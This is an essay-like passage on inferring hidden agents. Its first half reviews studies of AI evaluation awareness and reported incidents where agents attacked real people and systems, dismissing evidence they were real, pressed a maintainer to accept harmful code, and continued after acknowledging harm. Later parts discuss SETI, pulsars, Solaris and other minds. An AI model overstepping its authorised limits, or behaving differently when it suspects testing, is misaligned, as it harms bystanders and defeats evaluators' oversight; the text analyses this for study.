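In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put language-model agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four. In early runs, some agents worked out that the habitat was a simulation. Every instrument read zero on the first shift because the simulated plant hadn't run yet, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Timestamps counted up from zero instead of showing a date, and two readings taken at different moments had the same timestamp. The crew had placeholder names. One agent recognised the simulator, BioSim,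 from its sensor names and the way it reported data. Another opened files outside its workspace and found a message labelled as test material.

Some of these cues are much stronger than others. A frozen clock may be a flaw in a simulation, like the ball that passes through a wall in a video game, but a real habitat could also have a faulty clock. Instruments could read zero because nobody has switched the plant on. Placeholder names are harder to explain in a real habitat because real astronauts have real names, so they probably came from someone who was making up a crew. An agent could recognise BioSim only if it already knew something about it.

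Habdank ran the plant for a simulated day before the agents arrived, added realistic dates, made the clock advance with each reading and gave the crew the names of living astronauts. After these and other corrections, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only three of the agents' reports from 672 episodes, and in those three the agent did not claim to be in a simulation. One agent cited the plant's consistent physics as a reason to disbelieve a message meant to dissuade it from protecting the crew. But consistent physics was no longer good evidence that the habitat was real, because Habdank had removed the inconsistencies.

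However, some of the models also produced a record of their reasoning, where the subject came up much more often than in the reports. Someone who read only the reports would have thought the agents believed the habitat was real. During the first six shifts, Grok 4.7 used a simulation word in 54 of 72 episodes, usually on the first shift. Its predecessor, Grok 4.6, did so in 11 of the 140 episodes with a record. Among three versions of GPT-6, the share ranged from 3% to 34%. Counting words is crude, since an agent can recognise a simulation without using the word, or use it when thinking about how to model the plant. But the agents introduced the words themselves, as they appeared nowhere in the instructions or tool results.

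Mentioning a simulation didn't predict what Grok 4.7 did next. Habdank later sent messages arguing that keeping the crew alive wasn't the agent's job. In each of two conditions, five of six agents had mentioned a simulation beforehand, but all six switched off life support in one condition and none did in the other.

Agents also suspect tests in more ordinary settings. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company where AI assistants divide up work for their employees. The agents often stated that they might be in an evaluation. An agent could find grounds for this suspicion in the plot. Two employees have the same confidential reason for avoiding the same colleague, one of them must work with him, and the chair keeps demanding reasons. This could happen in a real office, but it is much more likely in one that researchers designed to force a choice between honesty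 and confidentiality.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's representation or statement that somebody is testing it rather than using it for a real task. Researchers can look for it in the model's internal activity or in what it writes. They can also check whether the model behaves differently when something suggests it is being tested, though a change in behaviour may have other causes.

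One method is to show a model transcripts of conversations and ask whether each came from a test or from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied this method, taken from a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, to 37 open models. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the earlier study. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones, but training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17.

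Some of this apparent ability was only format recognition. Multiple-choice questions usually come from tests, so a model can score well by recognizing the style. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which style and purpose varied independently, so some test-style prompts came from real use and some casual ones came from tests. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model that had scored 0.676 dropped to 0.508. That model had learned that a prompt's style usually matches its purpose, much as infants in the experiments with coloured balls seemed to expect order to come from people, and both cues fail when the usual association doesn't hold.

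Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for a representation of whom the model is talking to. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one stating that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in internal activity as a "direction" that separated the two, then checked whether it also separated real users' messages from questions in a test of honesty. Every model scored above 0.7 on the same scale at its best layer, but some layers scored below chance. This is evidence of a representation, although the users' messages and the test questions also differ in style.

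The models rarely mentioned a test. Another language model graded 3,000 answers from each and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. How test-like a prompt appeared in a model's internal activity also didn't reliably predict whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in most of the models it was no stronger than for a random direction. But when Heidari and colleagues shifted the internal activity of three of the models towards the evaluation side, those models mentioned tests more often. The internal representation can therefore influence what a model writes, although the text usually doesn't reveal it.

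Nayan and colleagues sent 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer reduced this to 13.2%, and telling them the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. Because the two statements had nearly the same effect, an observer couldn't tell from a drop in compliance whether a model thought it was being tested. Both statements may simply have reminded the models to be careful.

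Nayan and colleagues also examined 15 correlations between measures from their different experiments. They found only one statistically significant correlation, between how well a model detected tests and how its safety behaviour responded to framing. A single score for evaluation awareness would therefore leave out most of the important information. For example, a model may represent tests internally without ever mentioning them, or recognise them in transcripts but not during its own work.

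### Real people mistaken for simulated ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, documented a more serious error in 2026. It had given agents based on seven models a hard cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people and organisations, according to AISI's August *Incident Report*. Agents using one model, Mythos 5, took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and pressed a human maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

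According to Taraz and colleagues, AISI's fuller technical report shows agents repeatedly reasoning that they might be in a simulation and explaining away evidence that they were dealing with real people. AISI called the evidence about what the agents understood a "mixed picture". In the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", doesn't depend on the agents' beliefs.

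In a follow-up published in November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer was real. The researchers judged 15 kinds of argument to be clearly invalid, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The table lists some of them and how often each appeared.

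| What the model cited | Share of answers | Why it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains an instruction file for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Human programmers use these assistants too |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | So do many real profiles |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that the maintainer is part of the solution |
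| The project's subject resembles the theme of the exercise | 21% | The agent found the project by searching for that theme |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agree about dates and events | 1% | Agreement is what a real world would produce |

The first two arguments have likelihood ratios close to 1. Suppose 60% of staged projects and 50% of comparable real ones have an instruction file. The file then multiplies the odds that a project is staged by only 1.2. The profile adds even less, because people who use a coding assistant are also likely to mention it. Treating the two as independent evidence would be the same mistake as counting a second driver's braking as new evidence when that driver was only reacting to the first.

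The argument from the theme involves a selection effect. Anyone who searches for projects about lamps will find projects about lamps, whether or not someone planted them. The match would be evidence only if the agent had found the project some other way. The last argument treats consistent records as a sign of an invented world, but they point toward a real one, because real records often agree by describing the same events, whereas someone inventing a world has to work to keep its records consistent.

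Järviniemi and colleagues then used a simulated copy of the incident to test whether better information would change the model's answers and actions. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a written summary, and the researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 would continue from. They first replaced misleading words such as "personas" with "people", then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider or had no connection with the exercise. In some runs they let the agent continue, and in others they asked it about the situation.

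After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm real people and was outside the exercise. But when it was allowed to continue, it pursued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

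The original summary may have helped the mistake persist. An agent that writes "persona" in its notes later reads the word as established fact. Such an agent needs to know which of its beliefs come from observations and which are guesses it wrote down earlier.

As its attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues asked another language model to judge whether the new tool results connected the maintainer to the exercise. It judged that the results counted against a connection in 18 of the 25 runs, were neutral in six, and supported a connection in only one. The evidence alone is therefore unlikely to explain the change in what the agent said.

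The agents also mistook simulations for real systems. The researchers built 100 other simulated scenarios in which a language model invented the tool results. In one, Mythos 5 saw what looked like a genuine security certificate from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It reasoned that no test could have such a certificate and concluded that it had reached the real site. This reasoning would be sound if the agent could check the certificate itself, but the language model inventing the tool results could also invent a successful check. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Most of the other models did so in fewer than 10%.

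These results don't mean that we can trust a model that says it's in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI of 0.76% for simulation awareness in internal deployment. Suppose that a model says it is in a simulation in half of all simulated tasks and 0.76% of real ones, and that one task in 1,000 is simulated. When the model says so, the probability that it is right is

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.0076) = 0.062,

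or about 6%. If half of its tasks were simulated, the same statement would be right more than 98% of the time. A model that has spent most of its training in artificial tasks may therefore be badly calibrated when it starts real work.

### Did the agents believe it?

Anthropic, the company that makes Mythos 5, investigated separate incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July 2026 Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

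Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results that the model had seen during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence of the real internet only three times, after about 1% of its actions. After 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, and after 27% it didn't address whether they were real.

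The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model in the incident. It had been told that there was no internet access, whereas the fresh copies saw each result without the preceding context. The model could reasonably start with a strong prior in favour of a simulation, but the evidence should still have made it less confident. If the odds of a simulation started at 1,000 to 1 and each result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent results would have brought the odds to about even.

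Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5's stated beliefs affected its actions by replaying the incident from just before the model committed to a harmful plan. When Anthropic added evidence of the real internet, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

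A careful agent would have stopped much earlier. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% probability that its target was real. When a researcher asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to at most 1 or 2%. If harming a stranger is 100 times as bad as abandoning a test unnecessarily, an agent should stop whenever the probability of a real target is above about 1%. Mythos 5 would then have had a good reason to stop even if it sincerely believed that the target was probably simulated.

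Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that translates it into short descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the descriptions suggested that something was real. The descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats this only as weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. The model may have had doubts it didn't write down, or no stable belief about this.

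Another model in the investigation, an unreleased research model, seemed to take the question more seriously. It spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and decided it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. As with Lem's silent creator, no check can expose a perfect replica, so the agent must rely on its prior. If one test in 1,000 accidentally connects to the real internet and one in 100,000 uses a perfect replica, an agent that finds a convincing internet should favour the real one by 100 to 1.

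That calculation assumes that replicas are rare because they take a lot of resources to build. A language model that makes up web pages on request needs far fewer resources, since it produces only what the agent looks at. If one test in 100 used such a system and the agent couldn't spot its mistakes, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation. As these systems improve, agents will have less reason to trust an internet that looks real.

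The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed this moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped in every run when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and in none when the statement said it was simulated. So a statement in the model's reasoning about whether the environment was real could determine whether it stopped, but the model didn't reliably reach the correct conclusion from its observations.

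Recognising that somebody is real doesn't always stop an agent from attacking them either. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its main mistake was thinking it had permission, since it attacked less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

### What the agents knew before they looked

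None of these agents inferred the existence of people from observation alone, because their training text describes programmers, tests, simulated worlds and arguments about whether we live in a simulation. When an agent sees a placeholder name and mentions a simulation, it may be working out what could have caused the name or repeating something that often follows such names in text, and the statement would look the same in both cases.

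Heidari and colleagues found evidence that some of this knowledge comes from text. The two models whose training stages they could examine already represented tests and real use differently after the first stage, when they had mainly learned to predict text. Later training to follow instructions made the difference clearer. Researchers therefore can't assume that the agent discovered this distinction in its environment. Learning it from text may still have involved inference, because predicting text well may require a model to work out who wrote it and why.

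Prior knowledge can also mislead an agent. Mythos 5 sometimes took the date 2026 as a sign that it was in a fictional world. A model's training text ends some time before people start using the model, so the true date can look like the future. A person waking from a long sleep could also be surprised by the date, but would probably consider that they had been asleep for a long time.

A clean test would need an agent that had never learned about people, makers or tests. In 2022 Jacob Cannell proposed raising agents in simulated worlds that don't contain such knowledge. This would remove the most direct source of the idea, but human names, convenient units or a language with a word for "creator" could still give the agent the answer. If the agents could talk to each other, they might develop their own stories about a creator, as Lem's personoids do, and later generations would learn these from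 their elders instead of from the evidence.

Filtering a language model's training text would be simpler but less thorough. Text written before computers contains no simulated worlds in the modern sense, but it does contain school examinations, puppet shows and gods. Removing every mention of people and their intentions would leave too little text to learn a language from. Researchers who want to know whether a model would talk about consciousness unprompted face a similar difficulty. Learners trained without text avoid this problem, but they can't report their conclusions in words.

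A test would also need an outside person for the agent to detect. Researchers could run many copies of the same world, with a hidden person intervening in some and an automatic process making equally frequent changes in the others. For example, the person might move blocks to help the agent reach a goal, while the process moved them on a fixed schedule. When the goal changed, only the person would move the blocks differently. An agent that had inferred a helper should expect this the first time the goal changed, before it had seen how the blocks moved afterward.

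Comparing worlds with and without a hidden person is useful even for models that have read about people. Suppose that in 70% of the worlds with a hidden person and 60% of those without, a model reports that somebody is intervening. The report then has a likelihood ratio of only 70/60, or about 1.2, and mostly reflects the model's tendency to give that answer anyway. If the figures were 70% and 5%, the ratio would be 14, and the model would clearly be responding to something in the world. Researchers would still have to check that it was responding to the person's purposes and not to an accidental difference, such as slightly irregular timing.

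Researchers should also measure more than a model's statements. A model that has inferred a helper should predict the blocks' movements better and use the help, and researchers should be able to change both by altering the internal state that represents the helper. An agent without a word for "person" could pass all of these checks. Mythos 5 had words for people, but its statements, internal activity and actions were often inconsistent about whether it was dealing with a person.

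## Agents too unlike the observer to be recognised

Mythos 5 had at least read about the kind of agent it was dealing with. An observer that met an agent unlike anything in its experience could record many of the agent's effects and still attribute them to weather, noise or a law of nature.

### Too slow, too fast, too large

An observer that changes something and waits for a response has to decide how long to wait. Suppose a hidden agent puts a block back on its square, but acts on only one night in 1,000. An observer that moves the block and watches for ten nights has a 99% chance of seeing no response. The lack of response is very weak evidence against the agent, but an observer that expects agents to act at its own pace may treat it as conclusive.

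Lem's Dobb visits the personoids once a year, and nearly 40 generations of them pass between visits. Even if he wanted to answer a personoid's question, the one who asked would have died long before his next visit.

An observer can miss an agent that acts so fast that each reading averages over many of its actions. If an agent corrects a lamp's brightness 10,000 times a second and the observer takes ten readings a second, the observer sees a steady light and may conclude that lamps are steady by nature. More accurate corrections leave less variation for the observer to detect.

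Slow instruments can hide natural sources in the same way. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed an odd smudge that she called "scruff" in the records of a new radio telescope. The telescope already had unusually fast recorders, but it took an even faster one to show that the scruff was a series of regular pulses, according to *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013).

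A spread-out agent may have too little effect in any one place to be noticed there. Suppose 1,000 lamps would each be on half the time by chance, but an agent raises this to 51%. In 100 trials, an observer watching one lamp should see it on about 51 times instead of 50, which is hard to detect because chance alone typically shifts the count by 5. An observer that adds up all the lamps should count about 51,000 instead of 50,000, which is easy to detect because chance typically shifts that total by only 158. But if the agent makes half the lamps more likely to be on and the other half less likely, the total stays near 50,000, and the observer has to guess which lamps are being influenced in the same direction.

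A very large agent may also leave the observer with nothing to compare its work to. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram suggests in *A New Kind of Science* that advanced technology might include machines with stars as components. We don't think we have seen any, but astronomers still can't explain everything they observe. If every galaxy in view were such a machine, we would probably think galaxies were naturally like that.

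### Goals the observer has no concepts for

An observer that lacks the concepts for an agent's goal may never consider the right explanation for the agent's behaviour, just as a dog can watch its owner fill in a tax return every year without understanding why. The observer may mistake the agent for a device, as with the triangle that wanted to avoid walls.

An observer that can't tell what an agent's goal is may still be able to tell that it has one. In *recognizing intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a machine of unknown purpose, with superconducting cables and dozens of meshing gears. Any agent pursuing a lasting goal has a use for materials that keep their shape, and many goals require moving force or electricity from one place to another. If a tenth of possible goals would lead an agent to build gears, and nature would produce them on one planet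 in 1,000, finding gears multiplies the odds that an agent was involved by 100.

But the one in 1,000 figure may be much too low. A commenter points out that natural selection has produced gears and electrical conductors on Earth, so the machine could be an animal or part of one.

Yudkowsky's argument also requires the agent's goals to have some order. An agent that wanted something different at every moment and in every place would have no use for durable gears. It couldn't achieve much, and nobody could recognise its successes.

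### Messages that look like noise

Some agents might be hard to recognise because they communicate so efficiently that their messages look random. Suppose a sender reports the weather on a planet where half the days are sunny, a quarter are rainy, an eighth are snowy and an eighth are foggy. If the sender uses the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, about 69% of the digits are 0s, and an eavesdropper could notice the imbalance. The most efficient code, which uses 0 for sun, 10 for rain, 110 for snow and 111 for fog, needs only 1.75 digits per report on average. If each day's weather is independent, the digits of this code look exactly like fair coin tosses. Any remaining pattern would mean that the sender could have used a shorter code.

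In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004) prove a similar result for light and radio waves. They imagine a sender who can arrange the light inside a long, mirrored tube in any physically possible way. Each arrangement stands for a different message. The sender wants to convey as much information as possible with a fixed average energy per message.

The information in a message is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each arrangement. Physicists use the same formula for the entropy of light in a hot cavity, and heat maximises entropy for a given average energy. The best code must therefore use each arrangement exactly as often as heat would produce it. On average, the number of photons in a state of energy ε is

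1 / (e^(ε/T) − 1),

where T is the temperature in units of energy. When the sender opens one end of the tube, the light that reaches a distant receiver has an intensity proportional to

ε³ / (e^(ε/T) − 1).

An ideal message has the spectrum of a black body, an object that glows only because of its temperature, and most stars come close to this spectrum. A sender with more power looks hotter. For a receiver who doesn't know the code, the likelihood ratio between an ideal message and ordinary heat is 1. Looking for patterns in particular frequencies won't help, because the ideal code leaves none.

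The proof depends on the strong assumptions that the channel has no noise, that the sender cares only about information per unit of energy, and that the receiver can measure everything about each photon, including exactly where it arrives or its sideways motion. Most receivers can't measure all of this. If the sender encodes information only in the photons' energy, timing and polarisation, or broadcasts without knowing where the receivers are, the best spectrum is proportional to ε / (e^(ε/T) − 1), which an astronomer could easily distinguish from the glow of a star.

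*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) also cites Shannon's result that, when there is noise, the best signal fills in the quietest frequencies, so that signal and noise add up to a constant level. Lachmann and colleagues present their own result as a thought experiment and don't show how to build a transmitter that would achieve it.

The result still suggests that efficient messages will be hard to recognise. Human radio signals often have a sharply defined frequency, which makes them easy to spot but limits how much information they can carry. Wolfram expects signals to need less of this regularity as technology advances, so a civilisation might be easy to detect only for a short time.

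### Why complexity isn't enough

Efficient messages can look like noise, and Wolfram argues that observers also can't identify agents by looking for patterns that are too intricate for nature but not random. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), he describes a spacecraft that reaches a planet covered in swirling patterns and sends in a probe. The pattern changes slightly, the spacecraft sends another probe, and soon the two seem to be having a conversation. We would say that the planet is only following the laws of physics, but a spacecraft exchanging signals with a phone mast on Earth would also be dealing with a physical process.

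According to Wolfram's "Principle of Computational Equivalence", almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those in a human brain. On this view, processes on Earth are no more sophisticated than most complex processes elsewhere, and the weather is already an alien intelligence. The difficulty is finding systems similar enough to us that we recognise what they do as intelligent.

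Wolfram's principle is a generalisation from experiments with simple programs, not a theorem. The observer would have trouble even without it, because a very simple rule can produce data that looks random, and Wolfram notes that many systems can generate prime numbers with no apparent need for intelligence. He also considers whether efficiency might be a sign of purpose. If a system uses the smallest possible rule for doubling a number, perhaps someone searched for that rule, but a natural process could carry out the same search.

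*SETI and Intelligent Design*, by the astronomer Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, explains that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look for evidence of technology without relying on complexity. The signal they could most easily find is a steady tone at a single frequency, which is about as simple as a signal can be. It would be evidence of technology because no known natural source produces one. Even masers, interstellar gas clouds that are the most efficient natural radio emitters, spread their signals over a band hundreds of times wider. Context also matters, since a giant green square would be simple but astonishing to find in another solar system. One of Yudkowsky's commenters makes the same point with a salt crystal shaped like a perfect dodecahedron, since salt naturally forms cubes.

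Shostak also argues that a sender with a message would save energy by using a narrow band. This is true if the sender wants attention, but one who mainly wants to convey information does better with a wide band. Suppose each one-hertz channel contains one unit of noise, and the sender has 100 units of power. By Shannon's formula, putting all the power into one channel conveys log₂(101), or about 6.7, bits per second, while spreading it evenly over 100 channels conveys 100 bits per second. But the spread-out signal is harder to notice, because it is only as strong as the noise in each channel, whereas the narrow signal is 100 times as strong. A search for narrow-band signals will therefore mostly find agents who want to be found, or who haven't learned to avoid wasting power.

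A better reply to Wolfram is that an observer can recognise purpose from how a cause adapts. A storm may compute as much as a brain does, but it won't change course in response to somebody changing what that course achieves. The causal tests of agency look for this difference, which Wolfram's argument doesn't affect. But astronomers can seldom run such tests, since sending a signal to even the nearest star and receiving a reply would take more than eight years.

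### How astronomers weigh a candidate

Astronomers instead work mostly by elimination, starting with faulty equipment, human interference and natural sources. They do this with good reason, because they have repeatedly discovered unknown natural phenomena but have not yet confirmed any extraterrestrials. In the early 1900s, people attributed complex radio signals to extraterrestrials, but the signals came from the magnetic region around the Earth. In the 1960s, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev suspected that two strong radio sources were artificial, but they were quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies.

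*The Search for Technosignatures* warns against both attributing anything unexplained to aliens ("alien-of-the-gaps") and never doing so ("nature-of-the-gaps"). There is always another natural mechanism to try, so an astronomer who insisted on ruling out all of them would never conclude that a signal was artificial. The review recommends choosing the hypothesis that best explains past observations and predicts new ones.

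The discovery of the first pulsar shows how this works. The "scruff" that Jocelyn Bell (later Bell Burnell) noticed returned when the same part of the sky passed over the telescope, not at the same clock time each day, so it probably wasn't local interference. In late November 1967 a faster recorder showed pulses about 1.33 seconds apart, which seemed far too fast for a star. Her *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (1979) describes how the group ruled out radar reflected from the Moon, satellites in odd orbits and a large metal building near the telescope. A second telescope also picked up the pulses, so the equipment wasn't at fault. The delay between the signal's higher and lower frequencies showed that the source was outside the solar system but inside the galaxy.

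Some of the group had jokingly called the source "Little Green Men", and for about three weeks they had to take the idea seriously. Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, tested it. If the pulses came from a planet orbiting a star, the planet's motion should alternately shorten and lengthen the time between them, by up to about 0.13 milliseconds each way for a planet moving as fast as the Earth. Hewish found only the change caused by the Earth's own motion.

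On 21 December Bell walked in on Hewish and the group's leader, Martin Ryle, discussing how to announce an alien signal. That evening she found a second source in a different part of the sky. Two civilisations were unlikely to be signalling to the Earth in the same odd way at the same time, whereas a type of natural object should turn up in many places. She soon found two more sources. The group dropped the idea of aliens in early January, before Hewish thought that the sources might be neutron stars, the tiny collapsed cores of dead stars.

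Hewish's group was right, but some of its evidence counted only against aliens who resembled us. Hewish's test could not have detected a transmitter drifting between the stars. It made aliens less likely mainly because the group thought any aliens would probably live on a planet. A civilisation that had spread widely might also have built many identical beacons.

A more recent candidate took much more work to investigate. In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) examined a signal that the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded in April 2019 while pointing at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The signal was less than four hertz wide and lasted about five hours. Its frequency drifted smoothly, as if the transmitter were moving, and it seemed to vanish whenever the telescope pointed elsewhere. No registered transmitter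 in Australia used that frequency, and the drift did not match the motion of any car, aircraft, satellite or space probe.

The researchers then looked for signals at other frequencies that had drifted in proportion at the same time. Of 111 matches, 36 closely resembled the candidate and another 27 were mirror images of it. All of these also appeared when the telescope was pointing away from the star, so they were human interference. The candidate and three of the lookalikes were separated by multiples of about 2 megahertz, a common frequency for the clocks in electronic devices. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that the candidate came from several signals mixing in human electronics, and that its strength happened to vary in step with the telescope's schedule.

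That coincidence is less surprising than it sounds because the software had searched billions of channels and picked out the most interesting result. The researchers turned their investigation into a ten-step checklist that includes checking the instruments, searching old records for similar signals and observing the target again with other equipment.

The current rules for announcing a detection are in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2010 version in June. Discoverers should ideally have more than one organisation check a candidate with different instruments and methods. If the investigators agree it is real, the discoverers should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the United Nations, and publish a peer-reviewed report with the data. Nobody should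 reply before international consultations. The declaration sets no numerical threshold for certainty and leaves discoverers to judge what is credible. Researchers also lack a common scale for comparing different kinds of evidence.

These standards make false alarms less likely, but they also make it very hard to confirm an agent that acts only once. In August 1977 an Ohio telescope recorded the "Wow!" signal, a strong, narrowband radio signal that lasted 72 seconds, the full time that a fixed point in the sky would have been in view. Nobody has detected it again, so nobody can say whether it was artificial. In 1974 astronomers sent a powerful message from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, but only once, so any aliens who receive it and follow similar standards will probably be unable to confirm that we exist.

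### Knowing an agent without understanding it

In Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), an ocean that seems to be alive covers most of a planet. The planet orbits two suns, so its orbit should be unstable, but it stays steady, apparently because the ocean corrects it. The ocean also builds huge, intricate structures and lets them collapse. It stays in one place, and scientists have studied it up close for more than a century and proposed many theories, but they still disagree about whether it thinks.

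The crew of a research station fire X-rays at the ocean, and soon afterwards living copies of people, apparently drawn from the crew's memories, appear on board. The psychologist Kris Kelvin wakes to find a copy of his dead wife. Nobody can tell whether the copies are a gift, an experiment, a punishment or a reflex.

The scientists still know quite a lot about the ocean. The steady orbit and the visitors are good evidence that something is causing them, and the visitors are hard to explain without something like an agent. The scientists also know that the ocean can at least hold a planet on course and build a convincing person from somebody's memories. Its limits are much harder to find, since it may never have done all it can.

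An observer can also learn what an agent responds to by varying one thing at a time, without a theory of what the agent wants. The ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* makes this difficult because it seldom responds to the same stimulus in the same way for long. But the visitors appear after the crew expose the ocean to X-rays, and the visitors they destroy stop coming back after the crew transmit a recording of Kelvin's brain activity into it. Each sequence happens only once, so either could be a coincidence.

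Near the end, Kelvin goes down to the shore and holds out his hand to a wave. The wave flows around the hand, leaving a thin layer of air between them. He repeats this several times with the same result, until the wave stops responding. Kelvin now knows that the ocean can detect a hand and fit itself around one, but not why it did so or why it stopped.

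## From agency to sentience

An observer can have evidence that a hidden neighbour has a goal without knowing whether it feels anything. By moving a block and a switch, the observer may have established that the neighbour wants a door to stay open, but not that it minds when the door shuts. Kelvin has the same problem in *Solaris* when the wave flows around his hand and he can't tell whether the ocean feels it.

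Philosophers have mostly asked this question about people. The problem of other minds is how anyone can know that other beings have thoughts and feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes everyday doubt about what a particular person feels from radical doubt about whether anybody else feels anything. Hardly anyone acts on the radical doubt, but an observer of an outside agent has to take it seriously, because the observer may know nothing about the agent's body or brain.

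Closer contact with an outside agent wouldn't necessarily help an observer tell whether it is sentient. The philosopher A. J. Ayer pointed out that a telepath who came to share your pain would only have a pain of their own. Similarly, if a simulator wrote its own feeling directly into the observer's program, the observer would have a new feeling but would still have to work out whether anyone else had it too.

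### Arguing from one's own case

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument from analogy in 1865. Mill reasoned that when something happens to my body, I feel something and then act. In other people I can observe only the bodily event and the action, in the same regular order. Since I know that a feeling connects the two in me, I should suppose that one connects them in other people too. Mill compared this to Newton's reasoning that the force holding the planets in their orbits is the same one that makes an apple fall.

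Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, turned the idea into a general postulate. Suppose that whenever we can observe both A and B, we have reason to believe that A causes B. Then observing either one makes the other probable when we can't check for it. For example, if A is pain and B is crying out, a cry makes pain probable. But Russell thought analogy supplied only part of our reason for believing in other minds.

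An observer that sees only effects cannot see the first step in Mill's sequence. It knows that the block is back on its square, but not what happened to the agent's body beforehand, or whether the agent has a body. Russell's postulate still permits an inference from the effect alone, but the philosopher Alec Hyslop warns against assuming that like effects have like causes, and prefers the safer principle that like causes have like effects. If my feelings come from physical states of my body, similar states in your body should produce similar feelings. The principle works well between humans because their bodies are so alike, but a program and its programmer may have almost nothing physical in common.

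Mill noticed that the argument from design for God's existence has the same form. Human works come from human thoughts and feelings, so superhuman works would come from superhuman thoughts and feelings. The inference to thoughts seems stronger than the inference to feelings. We can tell from a bridge that somebody worked out how much weight it had to carry, but usually not whether they enjoyed the work.

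Critics object that an argument from analogy reaches a conclusion nobody could ever check, and that it generalises from a single case. Stemmer reports in *The Hypothesis of Other Minds* that the philosopher Robert Pargetter added that analogies are reasonable only if there are enough relevant similarities and no relevant differences. Hyslop and Frank Jackson reply that nobody could refute the conclusion either, and that one case is enough if it reveals a real link between feelings and behaviour.

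One case can support a prediction about others if they are already known to behave alike. A chemist can measure the melting point of one pure sample and predict the next because chemists know that samples of the same pure substance behave alike. Nobody knows this about minds that run on different machinery. The observer's own case also isn't a random sample, because only an observer with feelings can start the argument, just as a lottery winner's ticket isn't a random sample of tickets.

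### Feelings as the best explanation

Pargetter proposed in 1984 that we believe in other minds, as scientists believe in electrons, because they best explain what we observe. He considered three rival explanations, all of which seemed implausible to him: that God controls other people like puppets, that I am the only one whose behaviour comes from mental states, and that other people's mental states are nothing like mine.

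Unlike analogy, this approach can extend to animals and people who behave or feel very differently from oneself. David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness, wrote in 1996 that it was probably as good a solution as we would get.

But the rival explanations are more plausible in a simulated world. Game designers control some characters like puppets. An artificial observer might be the only program of its kind in its world, and an outside agent's mental states might well be nothing like the observer's.

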